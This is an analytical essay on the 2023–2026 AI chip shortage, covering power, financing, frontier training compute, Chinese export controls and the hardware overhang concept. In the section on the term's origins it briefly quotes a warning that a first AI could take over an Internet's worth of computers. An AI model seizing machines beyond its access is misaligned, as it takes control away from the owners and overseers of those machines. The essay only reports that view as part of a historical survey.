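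The remark is good evidence about Microsoft, since admitting to idle chips is embarrassing for a chief executive. But he gave no number, and Microsoft had partly caused the shortage of buildings itself. In late 2024 the company slowed its data-centre construction and abandoned gigawatts of leases. SemiAnalysis estimates that the slowdown in Microsoft's own construction amounted to 1.5 gigawatts, enough for about a million H100s if each draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. Platformonomics calls the episode "The Big Pause" and says its cause is still unclear, though Microsoft was renegotiating its relationship with OpenAI at the time.

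Nadella may also have wanted to reassure investors, because he described the problem as a lack of power rather than a "compute glut". TechRadar notes that OpenAI was urging the US government to massively expand electricity generation, so its partner Microsoft's account of unplugged chips was useful to its case.

Late buildings have held up other companies. In September 2026, Oracle sent a force-majeure notice (a claim that events beyond its control excuse it from a contract), seeking to defer payments if a huge data centre in New Mexico were delayed. Bloomberg's *Wall Street’s AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply* adds that some customers can leave their contracts if a project runs 180 days late. In the summer of 2026, some GPU capacity that Microsoft was renting arrived late, and the cause could have been a lack of buildings, chips or both. The delays lowered Microsoft's spending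 by about 10% in the quarter, but lowered its forecast for the year by only $5 billion, or 3%.

There is also a good deal of evidence against electricity as the main limit for the whole industry.

- Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose by almost half between October 2025 and April 2026. Buyers would hardly have increased their orders so much if most of them had nowhere to put the chips.
- By the end of 2025 the main chip designers were taking almost all the world's HBM, and memory prices then rose steeply. If buildings had been the tighter limit, chip designers would have had less reason to compete for memory.
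- In April 2026 Hood listed GPUs, processors and storage as the things Microsoft would be short of.
- Nvidia says that its hyperscale partners had its newest systems running about a month after they arrived, half the time the previous generation took. Their buildings must have been ready.

Microsoft's budget supports this. By the autumn of 2026 about 75% of its capital spending went on short-lived equipment such as GPUs, up from 50% a year earlier, so it probably had more powered space to fill. It had also worked around its shortage of buildings by renting from others, such as Nebius, with which it signed a contract worth nearly $20 billion. That helped Microsoft but did not increase the total supply of computing power until Nebius had put up its own buildings.

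In 2025, buildings probably limited some companies, especially Microsoft, while components still limited the industry as a whole. The two limits were close enough that relieving one would soon have made the other the constraint. Spending more relieves either limit only slowly. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026) reports that the guarantees Nvidia gave in August 2026 for OpenAI's campus in Ohio cover 4.25 gigawatts in nine buildings, but that Nvidia expects the first guarantee to take effect only in its 2029 financial year, which starts in early 2028. Kress has said that land, power and building shells will be a priority in future financing deals.

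### Had money become tighter by late 2026?

For neoclouds, money had clearly become a limit. On 14 October, after a report of high US inflation, CoreWeave's shares fell 16% and Nebius's 11%, according to Mikolajczak, Kumar R and Chauhan's *Red hot CPI report fuels AI rout*. The yield on a bond CoreWeave had issued in June had by then risen from 9.6% to 15%. Huang, who had spent three years talking about chip shortages, told CNBC that month that "the demand of the capital is much greater than the availability of the capital". He expected the capital shortage to be solved, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Turmoil hits AI buildout as neoclouds face pressure, credit risks mount*.

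Bloomberg spoke to more than 30 bankers, fund managers and other financiers involved in data centres, and all of them said raising money had become much harder within months. At least 18 data-centre financings carried yields of 10% or more. Some lenders had nearly reached the limit of what they could lend to the industry, whatever the interest rate.

Higher interest alone would not have stopped most purchases. For an owner who borrows $45,000 for a chip, repays it over four years and rents the chip out 80% of the time, a rise in the interest rate from 10% to 15% adds about 22 cents to the cost of each rented hour, and H100s were renting for $2.74 an hour. A refusal to lend could have stopped purchases, and loans to buy chips were among the worst hit. Infobae's *Bancos e inversores frenan los préstamos para centros de datos de IA* (2026) cites lenders' fear that such loans will outlast the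 chips' useful life. Michael Arougheti, who runs the investment firm Ares, said he would stay out because he did not know how to judge how quickly the technology loses value.

Hyperscalers now needed to borrow, but they were still able to. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than their operations brought in between July and September, whereas a year earlier they had $36.4 billion left over, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Finance.ua attributes $33.5 billion of the shortfall to Amazon, while Asianet Newsable gives Amazon's share as $7.6 billion. Investors disliked the spending, which contributed to a fall of more than $1 trillion in the value of Nasdaq 100 companies on 30 October.

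Hyperscalers had nevertheless sold $296 billion of bonds by mid-November, more than the $250 billion that Goldman Sachs had forecast for the full year. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI bubble fears push lenders that bankrolled boom to pull back* reports that the gap between the interest hyperscalers and the government pay on ten-year bonds had widened by only about half a percentage point during 2026. None of the companies planned to cut back. Their combined capital spending forecast for 2026 was almost the same in October as in July, Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expected its spending to pass $300 billion.

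The effect on chip sales depends on whether hyperscalers, which are richer, buy the chips that other customers give up. Those other customers bought 44% of Nvidia's data-centre products in the autumn quarter. If a fifth of their orders fell through, hyperscalers would have to buy about 16% more to make up for it, which seems manageable for companies that say they are short of GPUs. If half fell through, hyperscalers would have to buy 40% more, largely with borrowed money, and Nvidia could well have chips left over for the first time since the boom began.

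## Did the shortage hold back the largest training runs?

The industry can be short of chips while a few laboratories get most of what they ask for. Nvidia decided who got H100s, and it favoured well-known AI developers and their cloud providers. The shortage may therefore have held back start-ups and ordinary cloud customers much more than it held back the largest training runs.

### What did developers say they postponed?

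According to *Nvidia H100 GPUs*, Altman said in 2023 that a lack of GPUs was delaying four of OpenAI's short-term plans. OpenAI ran short of GPUs again in February 2025, when it released GPT-4.5.

| Postponed | When | What the missing chips would have done |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning (adapting a model to a customer's own examples) | 2023 | Small training jobs for customers, then serving the results |
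| Dedicated capacity for single customers | 2023 | Serving users |
| Inputs of up to 32,000 tokens | 2023 | Serving users |
| Multimodality, such as image input | 2023 | Mostly serving users |
| GPT-4.5 for subscribers paying $20 a month | February 2025 | Serving users |

In February 2025, a GPU shortage delayed part of the release of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had already trained. Sam Altman wrote that the company was "out of GPUs" and would add tens of thousands the following week, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has run out of GPUs, says Sam Altman* (2025). Until then, only subscribers paying $200 a month could use the model. OpenAI had planned to release it to the cheaper subscription tier at the same time (TechSpot, 2025), so the shortage delayed that tier's access by about a week.

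This record probably understates the effect on training. Companies have to explain delayed features to customers, but they have no reason to announce training runs they never started. Adam D'Angelo, Quora's chief executive, said in 2023 that the shortage was limiting both product launches and model training in ways that outsiders could not see. Developers can also use the same chips to train models or to serve users, so OpenAI may have protected its training runs by making users wait.

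Some indirect evidence suggests that the shortage delayed training. Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, which Elon Musk thought might need 30,000 to 50,000 H100s. Pascal guessed that Microsoft's cloud had 10,000 to 40,000 H100s in August 2023, mostly for OpenAI. A run of that size would have taken most or all of them when OpenAI was already short of chips for its users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI began training GPT-4.5 around May 2024, a year after Altman's remark. More chips might have let it start several months earlier, though OpenAI also needed time to design the model and Microsoft had to build somewhere to train it.

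### How fast did the largest runs grow?

Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The total is roughly

number of chips × peak speed of each × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can do about 10^15 16-bit floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. If the chips achieved 30% of that, OpenAI used between 0.9 × 10^26 and 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The table uses the same 30% and the same range of durations for GPT-4 and for Grok 3, which xAI trained at Colossus 1 in Memphis.

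| Model | Released | Chips | Training compute (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 10,000–25,000 A100s | 0.7–3 × 10^25 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 40,000–100,000 H100s | 0.9–4 × 10^26 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 100,000 H100s at first | 2–4 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | | 5 × 10^26 |

The figure for Grok 4 is from Epoch AI, which called it the largest known training run. Epoch AI also estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of fourfold to sixfold. At fivefold a year, training compute would have grown about 23-fold in the 23 months between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. If the two runs lasted equally long, OpenAI's actual increase was between 5-fold and 32-fold.

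If supply had limited the largest training runs, this growth should have slowed in 2023, when waits were longest, and recovered as deliveries rose. A two-year halt would be obvious because it would leave the largest runs 25 times smaller than the trend implies, but a six-month delay would leave them only 2.2 times smaller. A delay of that length could easily go unnoticed, since the estimates for GPT-4.5 alone differ by a factor of more than four.

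The largest runs might also have grown more than fivefold a year if chips had been plentiful. Investors had far more money for AI after ChatGPT, and the earlier trend began when much less money was involved. The continued trend is good evidence that the shortage did not severely limit the leading laboratories, but weaker evidence that they got every chip they could have used.

### Why did GPT-5 use less?

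OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than it had used for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Each earlier whole-numbered GPT had used roughly 100 times as much as the one before. The drop alone does not show that OpenAI had run out of chips.

Epoch AI attributes it mainly to a change in training methods. Developers first pre-train a model on a huge body of text, then post-train it to follow instructions and work through problems. Until about September 2024, they typically used 100 times as much computing power for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for "reasoning" models then made extra post-training at least as useful as extra pre-training. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let developers get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. For example, a model that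 previously needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could be matched with $20 million of pre-training and the same amount of post-training.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But that would have required more experiments, time and high-quality training data, and Anthropic's models were already outperforming OpenAI's at coding. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI instead scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could before releasing it.

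Chips are part of this explanation, because Epoch AI lists computing power for experiments among the things OpenAI lacked. A smaller model also takes less computing power to serve, which would have mattered to OpenAI after it ran out of GPUs for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI is unsure how important that was, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and then used it to teach a smaller one. Still, OpenAI's total computing power roughly quadrupled during 2025. If chip supply had been the main limit on its largest training run, OpenAI would probably have made that run bigger.

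In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, while fivefold yearly growth would have multiplied it by 56. Some models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, were larger but did not clearly beat the best smaller ones. Because the best models no longer came from the largest training runs, their slow growth in compute is poor evidence of a chip shortage.

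The saving could not last long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training after eight months, and further growth would then raise total training compute almost as fast. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

### What share of the chips did a record cluster need?

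xAI's Colossus 1 reached 100,000 H100s in September 2024, the largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's records at that date. To compare it with the world's supply, different chips need a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts them into H100 equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers by the H100's. An A100 counts as about 0.32 of an H100.

Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to sales of about 0.28 million H100 equivalents in 2022, 1.29 million in 2023 and 5.31 million in 2024. Colossus 1 therefore held 1.9% of the computing power sold in 2024, and 1.5% of that sold from 2022 through 2024.

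| Cluster | H100 equivalents | Share of that year's sales | Share of all sales from 2022 to the end of that year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4's, 2022 | 3,200–7,900 | 1.1–2.8% | |
| Colossus 1, September 2024 | 100,000 | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| New Carlisle, December 2025 | 470,000 | 3.6% | 2.4% |

New Carlisle is the site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic. Its shares of chip sales are based on Epoch AI's later estimate that sales since 2022 had reached about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. The shares are approximate because most of the sales estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5, and the 2022 total leaves out some manufacturers. A data centre's users may also divide it among several jobs, so a single training run may use only part of it.

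The largest cluster needed only a few percent of the world's AI chip output. Between 2022 and 2024, AI chip sales grew 19-fold, about as much as the largest cluster did. The largest training run could therefore grow much larger without taking a bigger share of the chips from other buyers.

Large orders were harder to fill in early 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 207,000 H100s outside China in the first six months of that year. A cluster of 100,000 would have taken almost half of them, and Nvidia would have had to disappoint most of its other customers to supply it. A cluster of 25,000 would have taken 12%, which was more realistic for a favoured buyer. Omdia's estimate is higher, at more than 300,000 H100s in the second quarter alone, but 100,000 would still have been up to a third of a quarter's output. In 2024, an order for 100,000 would have been less than 4% of the H100s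 and H200s sold outside China.

Total chip output could well have been too low for a 100,000-chip training run in the first half of 2023, but it no longer was by late 2024. By then a developer mainly needed money, a building and Nvidia's willingness to sell it the chips. At $28,000 per chip, about the middle of the 2024 price range in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, 100,000 H100s cost $2.8 billion before servers, networking and construction.

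Concentrating chips on one site also mattered. It allowed xAI to hold the record with a relatively small supply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts xAI last among five leading developers at the end of 2025, with 615,000 H100 equivalents to OpenAI's 1.74 million. About 550,000 of xAI's were in its two Memphis data centres.

### How long can a run outgrow the supply of chips?

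A single run can outgrow chip output for a while in the same way as a laboratory can, by taking a larger share each year. If it starts with a share *s* of output, and grows by a factor *a* each year while output grows by a factor *b*, then after *t* years its share is

*s* × (*a* ÷ *b*)^*t*.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the leading training run started at 2% of output and grew fivefold a year while chip output kept growing 2.5-fold, its share would double every year. It would reach 16% after three years and 64% after five, and by the sixth year the run would need more chips than the world produces.

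That calculation puts the date too early, because developers can increase training compute without buying more chips. They can train for longer, keep the chips busier, or use 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a site that started with 2% of chip output would need about 14 years to reach 100%, because output is growing too. But developers can't lengthen runs or improve efficiency forever, so growth in training compute must eventually slow towards growth in chip output.

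Other limits would probably apply long before one run used every chip. The developer and its competitors also need chips to serve users and do research. Factories could keep up only if somebody paid for much more capacity. Epoch AI calculates that, once the leading laboratories use most of the world's supply, continued fourfold yearly growth would require capital spending on AI to more than double every year, from around $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

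### How did OpenAI divide its computing power?

A laboratory short of chips can run fewer experiments or serve fewer users instead of shrinking its largest training run. Epoch AI has estimated how OpenAI divided its 2024 spending on cloud computing.

| Use | Spending in 2024 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final training runs of released models | About $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Experiments and other research and development | About $4.5 billion | 66% |
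| Serving users | $1.8 billion | 26% |

Final training runs are the ones that directly produce a released model, such as GPT-4.5 or GPT-4o. The second row includes smaller trial runs, models that OpenAI never released, and generating artificial training data.

The totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last few months of the year. OpenAI spread part of its research spending over several years in its accounts, and Epoch AI assumed a period of two years. If the period was four years, final runs were an even smaller share. The table leaves out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

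Like OpenAI, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai spent most of their research and development computing budgets before the final run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates from stock-market filings that final runs took 22.6% of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The comparable estimate for OpenAI is 9.6%. The final runs' share of the calculations performed may be larger than their share of spending, since chips sit idle more often during experiments.

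On these figures, OpenAI could have doubled its spending on final runs by cutting its other research by about 11%. But a large run uses its chips all at once, so an annual average makes this look easier than it would have been. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 386,000 at the end of 2024. If its supply grew steadily, it had about 200,000 in July 2024, when it was probably training GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 of them, or 20% to 50% of its supply. A run twice as large would have taken 40% to 100%, forcing OpenAI to sharply reduce its research or its service to users for several months.

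This is the best quantitative reason to think that chips limited the size of GPT-4.5, but the limit did not last long. By the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, and 100,000 would have been about 6% of that. By then it was also splitting its computing power roughly equally between research and serving users, so users were taking a growing share of a much larger total.

Developers use experiments to find out which methods are worth applying at full scale. If a shortage forces them to cut experiments one year, the next year's model could be worse or arrive later, even if its final training run gets all the chips it needs. Epoch AI's account of GPT-5 fits this pattern.

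### Were Chinese laboratories different?

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Offering more money would not have let DeepSeek buy H100s legally. But that limit came from US policy, and factories were making growing numbers of H100s for customers elsewhere.

Nvidia sold Chinese customers the H800, and a similar version of the A100 called the A800, until the US government banned both in October 2023. From February 2024 it sold the H20, which has about 15% of an H100's peak speed. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies bought about 960,000 H20s in 2024 for $11.6 billion and received the computing power of only 144,000 H100s. At the $25,000 per H100 that Epoch AI uses in the same data, that money would have bought about 460,000 H100s, so the H20 was a bad bargain for training.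 The comparison somewhat understates the H20's usefulness for inference, because its fast memory makes it better at that than its peak speed suggests. But buyers' willingness to spend so much on it supports Liang's claim that money was not the main problem, at least for some companies.

Huawei, the largest Chinese chip designer, sold the equivalent of another 180,000 H100s in 2024. Together with the H20s, that makes about 324,000, or 6% of world sales, excluding smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rented abroad. A cluster the size of Colossus 1 would have needed 31% of this supply, compared with 1.9% of the world's. Epoch AI's data-centre records show that Alibaba's site at Zhangbei passed 100,000 H100 equivalents in January 2026, sixteen months after Colossus 1. The gap between the largest sites remains wide, as Huawei's site at Horinger has 7% of the capacity of xAI's Colossus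 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

The rules probably reduced the world's total computing power as well as China's share of it. If an H20 needs about as much packaging as an H100, Nvidia could have packaged 960,000 H100s instead of the H20s. That would have added about 820,000 H100 equivalents to the year's output, or 15% of everything sold in 2024.

Unlike DeepSeek, some Chinese developers had too little money for the largest training runs. Z.ai spent $216 million on research and development computing over a year, and MiniMax spent $141 million, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion. By Denain and Wu's percentages, each spent only about $30 million on its final training runs. Neither could have paid for a run like GPT-4.5's even if Nvidia had been free to supply the chips, though investors might have given them more money if better chips had been available.

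## What do the shortages say about a hardware overhang?

The largest AI data centres of 2024 and 2025 each held about 2% of the computing power that chipmakers had sold since 2022, and most of the rest was in use for other work. A developer who suddenly wanted ten times as many chips for one purpose might have found them among those already running, without waiting for new ones to be made. This is one of several situations that people call a hardware overhang. The shortages are good evidence against some of them but hardly any evidence against others.

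### Where the term comes from

A common prediction around 2010 was that affordable computers would match the human brain's computing power within a few decades, and that human-level AI would follow soon after. Shulman and Sandberg (2010) responded in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* by asking what would happen if software turned out to be the obstacle instead.

Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about their talk, distinguishes two possible obstacles to human-level AI. If the obstacle is hardware, the first such AI will need about as much computing power as its makers can afford, leaving little for extra copies. If the obstacle is software, computers will keep improving while researchers look for the right ideas, so when they succeed they will have far more computing power than one AI needs. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang"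 and thought it could make further progress very sudden, because developers could run many copies at once.

Later writers changed the meaning. *Hardware overhang* (2018), by AI Impacts, a project that studies how AI may develop, covers any large quantity of hardware that people could divert to powerful AI once the software exists. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, stressed that the waiting computing power would be cheap. The entry *Computing Overhang* on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality, instead describes new algorithms that use existing computing power far more efficiently. Some writers also include other people's machines. *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011) quotes a warning that the first AI would find "an Internet worth of computers to take over".

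*Taboo “compute overhang”*, a LessWrong post, suggests avoiding the term because researchers were using it in so many ways. When the author asked friends for a definition, they most often said that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author considered this definition useless because, with good enough methods, very little hardware would be enough.

For the accelerator market, three situations matter:

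- chips that somebody owns but nobody is using;
- chips that developers could buy quickly and cheaply but have not bought;
- chips that are busy, but that their owners could move to another purpose or make more productive with better software.

### Were chips standing idle?

Owners had good reasons to keep their accelerators running. At mid-range contract prices in March 2026, an idle H100 cost its owner about $20,600 a year in lost rent. Customers were also waiting. Safra Catz, then Oracle's chief executive, said in March 2025 that the company was "still waving off customers", according to Tunguz's *What if we run out of capacity*. *Nvidia chips sold out?* (2025) quotes Kress's claim that installed GPUs were "fully utilized". In June 2026 the investment firm Apollo (2026) still described on-demand capacity as effectively sold out.

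Catz and Kress were both selling something, but the rise in H100 rents in 2026 supports them.

The known exceptions are small compared with the world's stock of AI chips. The H20s that export controls left Nvidia holding in April 2025 were equivalent to at most 105,000 H100s, or about 1.5% of the computing power sold from 2022 to 2024.

The chips that Nadella could not plug in are harder to count. If Microsoft had bought enough chips for all the data center construction it put off, it would have had about a million spare H100s. That is 5% of everything sold by the end of 2025, and the share would be somewhat higher if they were Blackwell chips, which do more work per watt. The real number was probably much lower, since a company that slows construction can also cut its chip orders. Nobody seems to have counted the chips that start-ups hoarded, but some of them reached other users through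 resale and subletting.

A chip can also be busy without working at full speed. Its arithmetic units wait for data from memory, for other chips in the cluster to catch up, and for engineers to fix failures. In *How Real is the GPU Shortage?*, Palazzolo reports that Gennady Pekhimenko, who runs the start-up CentML, thought founders had enough chips but did not know how to use them efficiently. CentML helps other companies run their models more efficiently, so he stood to benefit from this claim.

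Even skilled developers get less than half of a chip's peak speed. Meta reported 38% to 43% when it trained the largest Llama 3 model in 2024 on up to 16,384 H100s. If an owner rents a chip out 80% of the time and the customer gets 40% of its peak speed, the chip does 32% of the work it theoretically could. Raising the 40% to 60% would add as much computing power as having 50% more chips, and perfect software could multiply a busy chip's output by 2.5 at most.

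This reserve is much larger than the stock of chips in storage, but developers would need better programs to use it. They have had strong reasons to look for such programs since 2023.

### Could developers have bought far more?

Before ChatGPT, a developer with more money could probably have built a much bigger cluster without a long wait. OpenAI's cluster for GPT-4 contained no more than about 3% of the AI computing power sold in 2022, and Nvidia's sales were slumping. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* points out that manufacturers were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games. Few of those would have been much use for training a large model, but some of the factories that made them could have made accelerators instead. The shortage began when many developers tried to build much bigger clusters at the same time.

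By the summer of 2023, Nvidia had more orders than it could fill at its posted price, so the industry could not buy many more chips cheaply that year. The same was true in 2026, when even Nvidia's very large purchase commitments added little to the next year's output.

*Taboo “compute overhang”* recommends defining an overhang as a situation in which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. It argues that the world's total supply matters less than how much hardware one laboratory could use if it wanted. There was some overhang by this definition, because Anthropic could rent all of Colossus 1 in a year when the industry was short of chips.

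However, there was a limit to how much computing power a company could gain by acquiring existing chips. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that a single company owns 10% to 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips at any time. If it acquired all the others, a company with 10% could increase its computing power tenfold, and a company with 40% only 2.5-fold, however much it was willing to pay.

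Chip production can also increase over several years. Bengio and colleagues judge that limits on production are significant but unlikely to stop the largest training runs from growing at current rates before 2030, as long as investment continues. Factories are slow to build, but they expect a leading company to sustain its growth for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. They also consider it technically possible for a developer to train a model in 2030 with 100,000 times as much computing power as was used for GPT-4, compared with 10,000 times at the current growth rate.

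That tenfold margin is room to grow rather than an overhang, because most of the chips don't exist yet and someone still has to pay for them. The judgement also covers only the largest runs, which can keep growing while other buyers go without chips. The judgement's condition about investment looked easier to meet when the report came out in February 2026 than it did that autumn, after lenders had become wary of data centres.

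Some people have wanted developers to buy up cheap hardware deliberately. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that if cheap, powerful chips accumulate, small groups may eventually build an extremely capable AI, and that so many groups would find it difficult to coordinate. It suggests that large, well-funded teams should spend heavily to stay at the frontier of hardware, though it concedes that this might speed up AI development. The hyperscalers have since spent on that scale for commercial reasons. Few cheap accelerators are now left to buy, but AI companies have far more accelerators in use than before.

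### What could developers do with busy chips?

Suppose a developer has two million accelerators, slightly more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025 in H100 equivalents. It trains its largest model on 100,000 of them (5%) and uses the rest to run experiments and serve users. Then somebody finds a method that gives the same results with a tenth of the computing power. The 100,000 chips can do what would have taken a million, and the whole fleet can do the work of 20 million, even if Nvidia delivers no new chips that year.

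The table shows how much effective computing power the largest training run would have, compared with the original run.

| Share of the fleet used for the largest run | Old method | New method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1 | 10 |
| 50% | 10 | 100 |
| 100% | 20 | 200 |

The middle row is the more realistic extreme. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of how AI laboratories might behave during very rapid progress, assumes that a laboratory at full speed uses 50% of its computing power for research on more capable models, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. Such a laboratory could put all of its capability-research computing power into one run and still serve every customer. If the new method also let models run on a tenth of the computing power, serving the same customers would take only 4.5% of the laboratory's total, which would free about another 40%.

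The world's AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025. At that pace, a tenfold increase in chips takes about two years, whereas better software can improve the performance of every suitable chip at once. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the computing power that infrastructure can support with the amount that a given capability requires. New factories increase the available computing power. A shortage slows that growth, but it doesn't limit how far better algorithms can reduce the amount required.

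The physical limit can still matter. In the paper's example, a more advanced AI needs 100 times as much computing power as a less advanced one, so a tenfold software gain would not be enough without more chips for the task.

The developer in the example would also struggle to use its whole fleet for one run, because the chips are probably spread across many sites and several generations. Taking chips away from customers is expensive, especially in a shortage. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic added $6 billion of annualised revenue in February 2026 and would have added more with more computing power. Scarcity therefore makes owners more reluctant to move their chips, but they could still do so if another use became valuable enough.

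One large reserve needs no new algorithm. devrandom (2024), in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, argues that the hardware that trains a human-level language model could afterwards run millions of copies of it. A rough calculation gives a somewhat lower number. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, and running the finished model takes about two. A cluster that trains a model on *D* tokens in *T* seconds can therefore process about

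3 × *D* ÷ *T*

tokens a second with the finished model. For 10 trillion tokens and 100 days, that is about 3.5 million tokens a second, or 350,000 copies producing ten tokens a second each. Even this may be too high, because chips usually achieve a smaller share of their peak speed when they generate text.

Sandberg's 2010 distinction works less well for today's AI. He expected that if the makers of the first human-level AI had used all the hardware they could afford, they would have little left to run copies. That is true if the AI needs all of that hardware to run, but training a language model takes far more computing power than running one copy. A developer could be short of chips throughout a training run and still have enough to run hundreds of thousands of copies when it ended.

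Chips can also accumulate while developers hold back, even if the chips are in use. According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, installed computing power keeps growing while a laboratory pauses its research, so the laboratory has more when it resumes. If the stock kept tripling every year, the laboratory would have about three times as much after a one-year pause. A chip shortage would slow this growth but not prevent it.

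### Does a shortage rule out an overhang?

To get from the shortages to the conclusion that there is no overhang, someone would need an argument like this:

1. Buyers want more accelerators than they can get at the posted price.
2. Owners therefore leave few accelerators idle.
3. Developers therefore cannot quickly and cheaply buy many more.
4. Developers could not give any one purpose much more computing power by moving chips from other work.
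5. No method that they could soon find would get much more out of each chip.
6. So there is no hardware overhang.

The first two statements were broadly true for large buyers during most of the period, apart from a few percent of chips. The third holds for the whole industry over about a year, but not for one rich laboratory or over three years. The argument fails at the fourth statement, because the owner of a chip that is busy serving customers can still move it to other work. The fifth does not follow from scarcity either, since a queue for chips is not evidence of how efficient the best possible algorithm would be.

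The fifth statement has a reasonable defence. In *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, a LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, one participant doubted that developers would reach human-level AI while leaving cheap, useful resources unused. A chip shortage makes this more plausible for software, because a laboratory that cannot get chips has a strong incentive to write software that needs fewer of them. Another participant replied that the ability to use a resource might arrive all at once, but admitted that the jump would then need explaining.

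Estimates of how much better software could become differ widely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calculates that if GPT-6, then a future model, were as capable as a human, its training would be 100,000 times less efficient than human learning. This is some reason to think far better methods exist, but weak evidence that anyone can find them quickly. Bengio and colleagues put past progress in algorithms at two- to sixfold a year. They say at the upper end, developers might need 10 to 100 times less computing power for the same capabilities by 2030, although sixfold progress a year for four years would reduce the requirement about 1,300-fold.

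At threefold a year, a tenfold gain in efficiency takes about two years, and developers can put it to use as it arrives. The reasoning methods behind GPT-5 may have brought a gain of that size faster, but OpenAI used the freed chips to serve customers and run experiments, and by early 2026 H100 rental prices were rising again.
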